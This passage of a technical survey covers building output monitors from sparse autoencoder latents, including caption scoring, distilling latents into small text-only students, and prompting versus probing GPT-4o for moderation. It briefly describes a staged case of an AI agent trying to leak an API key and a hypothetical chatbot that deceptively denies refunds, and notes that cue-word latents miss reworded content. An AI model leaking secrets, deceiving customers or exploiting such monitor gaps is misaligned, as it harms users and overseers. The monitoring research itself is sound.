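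The difference matters only on tokens where at least k other latents score above t, so it shrinks as the threshold rises. The operator could also ignore the other latents' scores and compute w·h + b directly, which is again a linear probe. But this probe may fire on texts where the latent was inactive, and the caption doesn't cover those texts.

### Writing and scoring captions

The caption connects the operator's concept to a particular w, so a bad caption means a bad detector. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline for writing captions. They ran SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their values listed, and asked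 what the passages had in common. They put the cost at $200 per million latents. Based on the token prices implied by their other estimates, the cost appears to be at least twice that, but still less than a tenth of a cent per latent.

Some latents have no simple description, so each caption needs a score. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had a model predict the latent's values from the caption. Paulo and colleagues instead treat the caption as a yes-or-no classifier and test it in two main ways. In detection, a model is given the caption and a passage, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent fires on those tokens. A caption that names the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

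With Llama 70B as the judge and 100 passages per latent, detection costs $588 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing costs $676, while predicting values costs $3,600 or more. Writing captions for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and scoring them by detection would therefore cost about $100. The scores are informative but far from exact. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 captions, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

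The caption also depends on which passages the caption writer receives. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the passages that activated the latent most strongly, the captions were short and specific but less accurate for passages that activated it weakly. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths led to captions that covered more of what the latent does, but some were too broad to be useful.

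A caption can score well despite this problem. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, tests each caption on 14 passages. Two have the highest activations, two are sampled in a way that favours high activations, and ten are random. Weak firings rarely appear in this test, and random passages are easy to rule out. A judge that always answered "no" would be right on ten of the 14, or 71%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, which takes firings from all four quartiles of strength and adds passages where the latent does not fire but a similar one does. For the lamp shop, the added passages might be about speaker cables.

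A caption that describes only a latent's strongest activations may be good enough for a monitor with a high threshold, because weaker activations never raise an alarm. If the shop hires more reviewers and lowers the threshold, some alarms will start to come from text the caption doesn't describe, so it is worth reading the passages just above the threshold as well as the strongest ones.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that captions assume every latent has a meaning to describe, although some latents may mainly serve the model's internal computation. They propose a check that needs no text. It compares a latent's encoder vector with the model's embedding of each token to find which tokens would make the latent fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives coherent groups of tokens for many latents in the early layers but for very few after the first third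 of the model, where a monitor would often read.

### Captions that cover more than the latent does

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a latent in the model Qwen3-4B whose caption described English negative contractions using "n't". It fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Anyone who chose this latent by its caption to detect such contractions would miss most of them.

One way to measure this problem is to have a language model write sentences from the caption and count how many activate the latent. Han and colleagues count a sentence as a success if it reaches half of the latent's top activation. They compared captions that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass with captions it revised after testing its guesses on new sentences. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, 30% of sentences succeeded for the single-pass captions and 80% for the revised ones. But when the task was to predict the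 latent's activations on existing text, the single-pass captions scored 0.65 and the revised ones 0.70. A test on existing text can therefore miss most of the difference between a poor caption and a good one. Han and colleagues tested only ten latents per layer, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to two layers of each model, using captions from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and their captions. They also trained their own caption writers on preference data in which the better caption was the one whose sentences activated the latent more strongly.

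| Caption writer | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21% and 28% | 34% and 28% |
| GPT-5 | 39% and 49% | 54% and 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% and 49% | 56% and 50% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% and 55% | 58% and 52% |

SAEExplainer was in effect trained for this test, so its lead over the two general models is less impressive than it looks. The improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude is more useful to an operator, who can pay for better captions. One default caption described a latent as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML buttons, written from that caption, gave an activation of zero. SAEExplainer's caption linked the same latent to the programming language Dart, and a sentence written from it gave an activation of 136, well above the recorded maximum of 81.

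These low success rates don't show that the latents themselves are unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested latents without using captions. It gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fired, asked for ten similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity, which is the share of the new passages on which it fired. Sensitivity averaged 92–94% for Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and 85–87% for dictionaries of about a million.

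In one dictionary of a million latents, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 with caption scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages does not seem to explain these failures. People compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with its real examples and rated 79% as indistinguishable, versus 83% for passages that had activated the latent.

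Tian and colleagues count any activation as a success, which is easier to achieve than half of the top activation, so their percentages aren't comparable with those in the table. But in early trials they found that adding the caption to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. Captions therefore seem less reliable than the latents themselves, and an operator would benefit from modelling some of the test sentences on the latent's examples.

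The high sensitivity figures have two limits. First, Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens or that often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. These made up 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. Monitors often look for rare things, so many of the latents they need may be untested. Second, the test measures whether a latent fires on texts like its own examples, which may cover only part of the operator's concept. The wiring latent would have perfect sensitivity if it fired on every passage about connecting wires to terminals, even if it never fired on advice about fuse boxes.

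### How many labels each method needs

The phrase "SAE-based detector" covers methods that use very different numbers of labels to decide what the monitor reads.

| Method | Labels used | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent chosen by its caption | none | the lamp shop |
| Latent chosen by testing it on labelled texts | from a few to a full labelled set | the SAE-A variant of Wu and colleagues (144 texts) |
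| SAE probe, a classifier fitted to many latents | a full labelled set | the Rakuten filter |

The shop's fresh sentences are also labelled data, because the shop knows which ones contain wiring advice. They don't affect the detector if the shop uses them only to see how its chosen latent behaves, but if it uses them to decide among the three candidates, it is using labels to choose the latent.

If the operator tests every latent in a dictionary on only a few labelled texts, some may match the labels by chance. A latent that fires at random on half of all texts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on exactly the five positives among ten labelled texts. If all 16,384 latents in a dictionary behaved that way, about 16 would separate the ten texts perfectly by chance. Most real latents fire less often, which makes chance matches rarer, but some would still occur. If the operator first uses the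 captions to cut the list to 20 latents, the expected number of chance matches is at most 0.02. Captions and a few labels therefore work better together than either does alone.

Many of the published successes are SAE probes, including the Rakuten filter and the classifiers of Kantamneni and colleagues. These results show that an SAE's latents contain useful information about a concept, but not that someone could have found a good detector by reading the latents' captions.

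Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, describe SAE latents as "competitive unsupervised detectors". Their main finding, mostly from probes and other concept directions, is that a concept shows up most reliably in the few tokens with the highest activations. They tested SAE latents in an appendix, using SAEs at an intermediate layer of a Gemma model for text. They discarded latents that fired on almost every text, on almost none, or too weakly. For each concept in a labelled dataset, they reported the latent with the best F1, using a threshold tuned on labelled validation data. The SAE was trained without labels, but they used a full labelled set to choose the latent and threshold.

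| Text dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PERSUADE (argumentative essays) | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.417 | 0.428 |
| El Capitan | 0.390 | 0.427 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.386 | 0.389 |

Because Goldberg and colleagues picked the best latent for each concept, these F1 scores are probably close to the highest that choosing a single latent by its caption could reach with the same dictionaries. Even this limit is low on PERSUADE. Using a random token gave the same F1 to three decimals as using the last token, perhaps because the tuned threshold flagged nearly every essay. If so, the best latents with maximum pooling did only slightly better than flagging every essay. On images, with an SAE from the vision model CLIP, maximum pooling gave an F1 of 0.48 to 0.67.

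Two of their findings do support the caption-to-detector procedure. Pooling by the maximum and by the mean worked about equally well, and on El Capitan and GoEmotions both did far better than using the last token, so the lamp shop's choice of pooling is reasonable. Performance also stayed about the same across a range of thresholds, which suggests that an operator who sets a latent's threshold from unlabelled traffic may lose little performance by missing the ideal value. For the other kinds of detector, performance usually peaked when only the top 5–10% of activations on the concept's tokens exceeded the threshold.

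### Which dictionaries are available

An SAE works only with the model and layer it was trained on. Goldberg and colleagues note that training one at scale takes a lot of computation and that few are public, which limited what they could test. Research from 2024 to 2026 used the following public SAEs, among others.

| Model | Dictionary |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) | Gemma Scope, from about 16,000 to a million latents per layer |
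| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope, about 32,000 latents; Paulo and colleagues also released captions for a dictionary of 262,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | more than 120,000 latents |
| Qwen3-4B | transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs |
| Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B | the SAEBench collection, seven designs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents |

Neuronpedia hosts captions for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and the GPT-OSS and Qwen dictionaries.

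These are fairly small models from 2025 or earlier, and most commercial chatbots run on something newer. An operator can still run one of them as a sidecar, as Goodfire did, on the text of the chatbot's replies. The latent then stays the same when the operator replaces the chatbot's model, though the threshold may need resetting because the new model will write differently.

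## The case for distilling a dictionary into a small text-only model

An operator with a sidecar has to run a second language model with billions of parameters on every reply to obtain activations. A text-only student is a small model that learns to predict, from the text alone, which latents would fire if the large model read the same text. The operator runs the large model and the SAE once to produce training targets, then runs only the student.

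The student model keeps the dictionary's thousands of candidate detectors, and producing more training data for it takes computing time but no annotation. Because it needs only text, it can classify messages written by people and replies from closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. It can also be small enough to run without a graphics card.

The student's scores predict how the teacher's latents would activate on a text. If the text is a reply from a closed model, the scores don't directly measure what that model computed while writing it.

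### How seq2feature works

The most direct test of this idea is seq2feature (2026), a 30-hour course project by one developer. Its three-step training uses an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B as the teacher.

1. Run about 4,200 documents through Gemma and the SAE. The developer used 1,200 web pages, 900 samples of code, 900 written-out chains of reasoning, 600 maths solutions and 600 chat conversations.
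2. For each span of text, record which of 2,048 selected latents fire anywhere in it, and how strongly. Recording whole spans avoids having to match tokens, because the student splits text into different tokens from Gemma.
3. Train the student to predict these records from the text of the span.

The student looks up one vector for each token, another for the pair that the token forms with its neighbour, and a third for its position. A transformer with 1.5 million parameters processes the combined vectors, and a final layer scores each of the 2,048 latents. The pairs help with short phrases such as "not harmful", because a list of single words would contain "not" and "harmful" without recording that they stood together.

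Storing every pair would take too much space, since a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 100 million pairs. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any pair into a number, can assign all of them to perhaps 20,000 rows. Unrelated pairs sometimes share a row, but the table stays small no matter how large the vocabulary.

The student took up 21 MB with its weights stored as 32-bit numbers. Rounding them to 8 bits cut this to 5.3 MB without any measured loss, making the student about 3,400 times smaller than Gemma and the SAE together.

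Replacing computation with stored lookups is an older idea. *Sparse Distillation* (2021) describes student models with up to a billion parameters, about three times as many as their teacher, the language model RoBERTa-Large. The students were still very fast because most of their parameters sat in a table, and each sentence used only a few of its rows. They did well on six single-sentence classification tasks. But the paper leaves tasks with long-range dependencies to future work, and a monitor that reads long replies may face many such tasks.

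The developer of seq2feature compared designs by a score called top-5 agreement.

| Method | Size | Top-5 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B with its SAE (the teacher) | about 18 GB | 1.00 |
| seq2feature, 8-bit | 5.3 MB | 0.956 |
| seq2feature, 4-bit | 2.65 MB | 0.936 |
| Bag of words | about 34 MB | 0.84 |
| Always naming the five commonest latents | – | 0.30 |
| Ready-made embedding model, no further training | 33 MB | 0.23 |
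| Five random latents | – | 0.07 |

The bag of words is a linear model that uses only which words a span contains, not their order. It scores surprisingly close to seq2feature, which beats it by 0.116 with less than a sixth of the storage. The developer ran about 300 experiments, which may have inflated the best score a little if they used the same held-out texts to choose the design and to measure it. That is unlikely to explain the lead.

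### What the headline score measures

Top-5 agreement is the share of the student's five highest-scoring latents that fire anywhere in the span, according to the SAE. A score of 0.956 means that, on average, about 4.8 of the five fire, though they don't have to be the five that fire most strongly.

About 138 latents fire on an average span. This seems to be a count among the 2,048 selected latents, because 138/2,048 is about 7%, which matches the score for random guessing. The student's 4.8 correct names therefore cover about 3.5% of the latents that fire.

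Top-5 agreement also scores only the five latents the student predicts, which can be the easiest ones. Suppose a reply gives out a customer's address, and the latent for addresses fires along with 137 others for features such as grammar, politeness and numbers. A student that always predicted five of those others would score 100% and miss every address. An operator monitoring one latent needs to know how often the student is right about that latent across all spans, which top-5 agreement doesn't measure.

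The developer also reports a score for how well each method separates spans where a given latent fires from spans where it doesn't. seq2feature scores 90%, the bag of words 75% and the embedding model 55%, while guessing would score about 50%. That chance level would fit either AUROC or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on firing and silent spans.

Neither measure gives the precision. If the 90% is balanced accuracy, the student might be right, for every latent, on 90% of the spans where the latent fires and 90% of those where it doesn't. On an average span, it would then correctly report 124 of the 138 active latents but also report 191 of the 1,910 inactive ones, so only 39% of its reports would be right. A higher threshold would remove many false reports and some true ones. The real figures will vary a lot between latents.

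On legal and medical text, which the training data did not include, the per-latent score fell to 75%, so seq2feature did no better than the bag of words did on familiar kinds of text. Top-5 agreement stayed at 94%. The student could still identify five latents with high confidence, but its advantage over guessing on the average latent had shrunk by more than a third. An operator who checked only top-5 agreement would hardly notice the change.

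A third score, the cosine between the student's predicted values and the SAE's true values, takes account of how strongly the latents fire. It is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. seq2feature reaches 0.54. For a single span with that cosine, even the best rescaling of the predictions would account for only 0.54², or 29%, of the sum of the squared true values. Firing strength matters to an operator who, like the lamp shop, sets a threshold well above where a latent starts to fire.

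The operator must also find the right latent. The developer paid $0.80 to have Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write new captions, then tested them on fresh spans. Of the 2,045 captions, 874 (43%) passed. The student never trained on the captions, so the failures don't affect its accuracy, but an operator would have to choose latents from a list of mostly unverified descriptions.

One of the developer's own examples is discouraging for an operator who wants to catch leaked personal data. Given a phone number and a US social security number, seq2feature's two top-ranked latents were for getting in touch by phone and for numbers in addresses and dates. It treated the social security number only as digits because none of its 2,048 latents were for private or harmful content. The two latents scored 4.2 and 3.4, close to the scores of around 4 on familiar text, so the output gave no sign that a concept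 was missing. Seq2feature also labelled chess moves as mathematics. Scores dropped to about 2 only for a Japanese sentence about a cat at a window, which it labelled as Python code. An operator can therefore use low scores to detect an unfamiliar language, but a missing concept may not lower the scores.

Choosing different latents would fix part of this. An operator could search the full dictionary for latents about private data and train a new student on those, which takes a few minutes. Rare latents need more text, because one that fires in one document out of 1,000 would appear in about four of the 4,200 documents. The teacher labels the text, so the operator can run it on more documents and look for ones likely to make the latent fire.

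Even a good student adds its own errors to the latent's. Suppose a latent fires on 60% of the replies that leak personal data, and the student detects 90% of those firings. The student then catches 54% of the leaks, plus any it happens to flag where the latent did not fire. More training on the latent's outputs can raise the 54% to 60%, but it doesn't teach the student to catch the leaks that the latent misses.

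The developer did not test seq2feature on a benchmark of harmful content. In the one staged demonstration, the student monitored two AI agents writing code together while one of them tried to leak an API key. When the student detected the relevant latent, the system paused the agents and invoked a larger language model. Scoring an exchange of hundreds of tokens took less than 150 milliseconds on average. The demonstration shows that a student can serve as the first stage of a cascade, but one staged leak is not enough to estimate how many real leaks it would miss.

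### Text and activations

It may seem strange that a 5 MB model with no access to Gemma's activations can predict anything about them. But a language model computes its activations from the text. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, point out that the activations at each position are a function of the tokens up to that position. We can write this as

h_t = f_W(x₁, …, x_t)

where x₁ to x_t are the tokens so far and W stands for the model's weights. The sampling that makes chatbots unpredictable happens later, when the model picks its next token. Anyone who has the weights and the full text can compute the activations exactly.

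A result called the data-processing inequality makes the consequence precise. If y is any fact about a text, such as whether it contains a leaked password, then for fixed weights

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

where x is the whole text, h is its activations, and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another. The activations can't tell us more about the text's content than the text does. A text-only student with the full text therefore lacks no information, but it does lack the computation that the large model has already carried out.

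Reading only the text can still be a serious handicap. The string "cGFzc3dvcmQ=" is the word "password" in base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. A large model may recognise it, and its activations could then make the word easy for a linear probe to read. The text contains the same information, but a student with 1.5 million parameters would have to learn to decode base64 first. A probe on Gemma's layer 20 reads activations produced by 20 layers that have already combined words into phrases and linked them to earlier sentences.

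The argument also depends on the student having the full text. A student that reads only a span lacks the text before it. In the lamp shop's chat, the sentence "It goes in the top one" could be about a brown wire or a spare bulb. Gemma's input would include the customer's question, which shows which one is meant, so the wiring latent might fire in one case and not in the other. A student given only the sentence would score both cases the same.

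Some latents depend on context more than others. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts latents that fire very often into six classes, two of which look difficult for a student that reads spans. Position latents respond to how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole context, and a span that begins in the middle of a document doesn't show how far its tokens are from the start of the context. Context-binding latents represent different content in different contexts, and they stay active over whole passages. Longer spans would help with both classes, but the student would take more compute to run.

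Finally, the inequality holds for fixed weights and for facts about the text. Suppose a company has two versions of a chatbot, and one has learned to deny refunds even when it internally represents the customer as entitled to one. Both versions write, "Refunds are not available after 14 days." Their activations may still differ, so a probe on the chatbot's own activations might tell them apart. A text-only student or a sidecar can't, because it receives the same sentence from either version. Distillation therefore gives up much more when the concept is a property of the model that wrote the text, such as an intention to deceive, than when it is a property of the text, such as harassment or a leaked phone number.

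### Which latents a small student can copy

If the student mainly lacks computation, it should do best on latents that take little computation to predict. Predicting a latent that fires on the word "invoice" takes only a lookup, while predicting one that fires on unsafe wiring advice in any wording takes some understanding of the text. The bag-of-words result of 0.84 suggests that a fair number of latents are simple to predict, or at least that there are usually five simple ones to name.

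Dooms and Wilhelm studied a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They estimated that 35–45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They attribute this to the training text, where some short sequences appear more than a million times as often as others, so an SAE can reduce its loss by memorising them. They also found that the last three tokens alone usually gave activations close to those from the full text, even in later layers. A table of tokens and pairs, like the one in seq2feature, is well suited to these latents.

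A minority of the latents in GPT-2's layer 8 did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. These latents seemed to have more interesting meanings when Dooms and Wilhelm looked at them. A small student model would probably copy them worst.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report much lower numbers, but they used a narrower category, single-token latents, which respond mainly to one complete word and its variants. To qualify, a latent's second-strongest token must score at most 70% as high as its strongest, and one word must fill at least 60% of its top 20 places. In Gemma 2 9B, about 23 of the 16,384 latents in one layer's dictionary (0.14%) qualified. In GPT-2 small, 364 did, but 91% of those were in the first layer, far from the middle layers where a monitor would usually read.

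The definition explains much of the difference. Dropping the requirement of a complete word raises the count for GPT-2 small from 364 to 4,227, and loosening the thresholds as well raises it to 7,171, which is still only about 2.4% of the 295,000 latents in the model's 12 dictionaries. But a latent that fires on "wire", "cable", "plug" and "socket" would fail even the looser test, though a bag-of-words model could copy it well. So latents that a short list of words can predict may be common even though latents tied to a single word are rare.

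Latents that seem to represent something deeper can also be simple. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for latents that track reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text. They inserted a few of the words each latent responded to most strongly, such as "wait" or "but", into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. For the rest, a language model wrote other non-reasoning texts that made them fire and reworded real reasoning until they stopped. None of the latents passed every test for tracking reasoning itself.

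Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty is partly responsible, as a small example illustrates. Suppose the activation vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts. The first is a value of 1 in the direction of a cue word like "wait". The second has the same total size on average but is spread at random over 100 other directions, with values of about 0.1 in each, because the same thought can be worded many ways. If the dictionary consists of exactly these directions, all at right angles, a penalty of λ times the sum of the latent values reduces each value by λ/2 and sets values below that to zero. With λ = 0.6, the cue's value falls to 0.7 and nearly all the others become zero. Ma and colleagues' bound implies that, on average, less than 0.3% of the second part's squared length remains. Real SAEs learn their own directions, so this example only illustrates a tendency. The experiments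 are better evidence.

Such findings make distillation easier but less valuable, because a small student can easily copy a latent that depends on cue words, but the copy will react to those words too. If the lamp shop's wiring latent actually detects "terminal" and "copper", a student could match it on 99% of spans and still miss advice that avoids those words. A keyword list would work almost as well for this kind of latent. Distillation is most useful for latents that are too complex for a word list but simple enough for a small transformer. The gap between 75% and 90% in seq2feature's per-latent scores suggests there are many such latents.

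A different teacher might have a larger share of high-level latents. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activations of chunks of text, from 32 to 512 tokens long, instead of on single tokens. All their SAEs used the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B and had 65,536 latents. The researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a concept that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. By this test, 17.2% of the sampled latents were high-level in an ordinary token-level SAE, and 34.8% in the simplest chunk-level design. The rest aren't necessarily word detectors, since a latent with no clear pattern would also fail the test.

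The difference was larger in a test on backtracking, which means switching from one plan to another while reasoning. After the researchers removed cue words, the two token-level SAEs found less than 5% of the cases and the best chunk-level SAE found 66%.

Chunk-level SAEs would also suit a text-only student because it could read all the text that determined the teacher's latents. Wang and colleagues ran each chunk through the model separately, without the surrounding text, so a student trained on the same chunks would not lack any context that the teacher had. A reply whose meaning depends on the customer's question would still be ambiguous, but to the teacher as well. High-level latents probably take more computation to predict, but it is unclear how small a student could be because Wang and colleagues didn't train one.

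### Shrinking the dictionary instead of the model

"Distillation" has another meaning in SAE research. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, distil a large dictionary into a small core of consistently useful latents. They worked with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, so that the smallest has to capture the broadest concepts. Their method runs in cycles of four steps.

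1. Train a dictionary of about 65,000 latents.
2. Score the latents in its smallest nested part by how much they affect the model's prediction of the next token. The score multiplies a latent's value by the gradient of the prediction loss along the latent's direction.
3. Keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Start again with the encoder vectors of that set frozen in place and everything else reset.

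After seven cycles, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections. SAEs built around these latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures, but their captions scored much worse at the strictest sparsity settings.

A core of 197 latents is easier to caption and check than a dictionary of 65,000. But using it still requires running the large model, because the encoder vectors are applied to Gemma's activations. A smaller dictionary also doesn't reduce the computation for a monitor that tracks one latent, because that monitor needs only one encoder vector.

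The method for selecting latents is also poorly suited to monitoring. Martin-Linares and Ling combine a latent's scores over many tokens by taking the 99th percentile. A latent that is inactive on more than 99% of the sampled tokens therefore scores zero, however important it is when it fires. Leaked passwords make up far fewer than 1% of tokens in normal text, so the core would almost certainly leave out a latent for them. An operator who wanted a smaller dictionary would do better to select latents by their captions.

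### Dictionaries built on small text encoders

Another way to avoid running a large model is to train the SAE on a small one from the start, such as the text encoders that search engines use. These encoders turn queries and documents into vectors so that texts with similar meanings end up close together, and they are typically much smaller than chatbots. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early example of this approach, applied SAEs to embeddings of scientific abstracts.

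In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the token activations of three existing encoders. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, 16 of which are active on any token, and took under two hours to train on one A100 graphics card. Clavié and colleagues then treated each latent as a word and ranked documents with BM25, a classic formula that scores documents higher for containing a query's rarer words.

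On 15 search benchmarks, where a perfect ranking would score 1, the results were as follows.

| Encoder | Encoder's usual method | BM25 on its latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, without training for search | – | 0.245 |

BM25 on the actual words scored 0.419, so the latents of the three search encoders contain more than the words do, but plain BERT's do not. The dictionary's quality therefore depends on what its encoder learned.

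Gemini 3 Pro sorted the latents into types, and Clavié and colleagues agreed with all 500 of the classifications they checked by hand. About a third of the latents were lexical, such as one for the word "bridge". Only 10% were narrow concepts, such as buying something, however it's phrased, and the rest were broad topics like archaeology or software development. A latent for a broad topic could help the lamp shop find replies about electrical work, but it probably wouldn't distinguish instructions from a product description.

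Unlike seq2feature, this design has no teacher to imitate, so there is no gap between a student's output and the "true" latent. The latent is whatever the encoder and SAE compute, and the operator can run both on all traffic. Like a student, the design also works on text from closed models. However, the dictionary can't contain anything the small encoder doesn't represent, whereas a student can at least be trained on the concepts of a 9-billion-parameter model. Clavié and colleagues tested search, not the flagging of unwanted content, so it remains unclear how the two designs compare.

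### Dictionaries made of questions

A text-side dictionary can avoid the problem of wrong captions if each entry starts out as a question. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) introduced QA-Emb, which represents a text by a language model's answers to a fixed list of yes/no questions. The paper used it to predict people's brain scans from the language they were exposed to. Asking a language model every question about every text takes a lot of compute, so the paper also distils the answers into a single model with one output head per question.

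For question number i, the distilled model gives a probability f_i(x) that the answer for text x is yes. The entry is

a_i(x) = 1 if f_i(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is a threshold. This has the same form as a detector that thresholds the output of seq2feature, but the teacher is a language model answering a question instead of an SAE. An operator can put "Does this reply contain a customer's phone number?" on the list and knows what the entry is supposed to mean before any training takes place.

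The difficulty is choosing the questions. QA-Emb gives a language model a description of the task and has it suggest questions. According to the summary in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) instead groups texts with similar meanings and asks a language model for questions that tell the groups apart. The summary adds that the resulting embeddings are about as good as ordinary, uninterpretable ones. However, questions that separate common groups of text may not cover something as rare as a leaked password, so an operator would need to add questions about rare content by hand.

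Getting the training answers also takes more computation than getting labels from an SAE. The 2024 framework puts up to 20 questions in each prompt. Answering 2,048 questions about each of 4,200 texts means 8.6 million answers, or around 430,000 prompts at that rate. An SAE marks all 2,048 latents each time Gemma reads a text. A monitor with only 20 questions would need one prompt per text.

The language model's answers are labels, even though nobody writes them by hand. The student learns the operator's concepts from these labelled examples, much as a probe does, and it will also learn the language model's misreadings of the question. Training with an SAE as the teacher needs no such labels, but the operator is limited to the concepts in the dictionary.

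## The case for giving a language model a description of the concept

QA-Emb asks a language model questions about a set of texts and trains a student model to copy the answers. An operator can skip the student and ask the language model about every passage. The description of the concept then replaces both the labels and the dictionary, so nobody has to write 144 examples and the concept doesn't have to match any latent. A description can also include exceptions, such as exempting the company's own support line from a rule about phone numbers. When the rule changes, the operator edits the description instead of retraining a probe.

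A plain "Yes" or "No" leaves the operator no threshold to adjust. But before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. A monitor can use the difference between two of them:

score = z_Yes − z_No

If the logits are 3.1 for "Yes" and 1.9 for "No", the score is 1.2. The logistic formula used for probes turns this into a 77% probability of "Yes", if we ignore all other tokens. The operator can use past traffic to choose a threshold, as the lamp shop did with its latent.

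### Prompting and probing on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI compared this kind of prompting with probes and SAEs in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They ran every method on four tasks, using an earlier ChatGPT snapshot of GPT-4o.

| Task | Data | Test positives | Test negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 2,610 passages that experts labelled by hand | 149 | 373 |
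| Violence | the same passages | 222 | 300 |
| Right or wrong answers | about 10,000 of the model's own answers to factual questions | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Sentiment | about 10,000 film reviews | 871 | 835 |

The other 80% of each dataset was available for training, including roughly 600 positive passages for harassment. The comparison covered five methods. All the probes read a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.

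- Zero-shot prompting asks the question without giving any examples, and uses the score above.
- Prompted probing also asks the question, but fits a logistic regression to the activations at the last token of the prompt.
- A raw probe reads the last token of the passage, without a question.
- The SAE probe takes each latent's maximum over the passage and uses the 1,000 latents, out of about 512,000, that differ most between positives and negatives.
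- Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023, asks the question about a set of passages and subtracts their last-token activations pair by pair. It then uses the direction along which these differences vary most. Labels only decide which end of that direction means "yes".

Prompted probing needed the fewest labels to do well. Its lead over the raw probe was widest with few training examples, and the SAE probe was about as good as prompted probing with many. Zero-shot prompting was a strong baseline, but any of the three kinds of probe could beat it with enough labels, and all three did so by a wide margin when classifying answers as right or wrong.

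That last result may be weaker evidence about fact-checking than it seems. GPT-4o answered each question five times, and Tillman and Mossing kept only the questions where all five answers were right or all five were wrong. The question alone determines the label, so a probe could do well by learning which kinds of question GPT-4o gets wrong. Small gaps on the moderation tasks also deserve some caution, because with 149 positives and 373 negatives, an AUROC near 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.03.

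LAT did about as well as prompted probing when labels were scarce, but it never beat asking the model directly. It may do worse in practice if positive passages are rarer than in the training sets for harassment and violence, where they made up half. If a share p of the passages is positive and the average activations of the two classes are a distance d apart, the concept adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along the line between them. This is 0.25d² when half the passages are positive and about 0.01d² when 1% are. With a rare concept, some other difference between the texts, such as their language, could easily produce more variance, and LAT would find that difference instead.

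Adding 1 to 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and on harassment and violence the results got worse as more were added. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the prompts may have become too long, since many passages are hundreds of tokens long. A classifier that combined the zero-shot score with the prompted probe was no better than the better of the two.

Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. Prompted probes transferred relatively well. SAE probes did worse in other languages than raw probes that had scored equally well on English. The differences were smaller in a second test, which measured transfer between single messages and conversations with several turns. Across the two tests and two moderation concepts, prompted probes transferred at least as well as raw probes in all four cases, while SAE probes transferred worse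 than raw probes in two.

Their advice depends on what the operator can afford.

| Situation | Recommended method |
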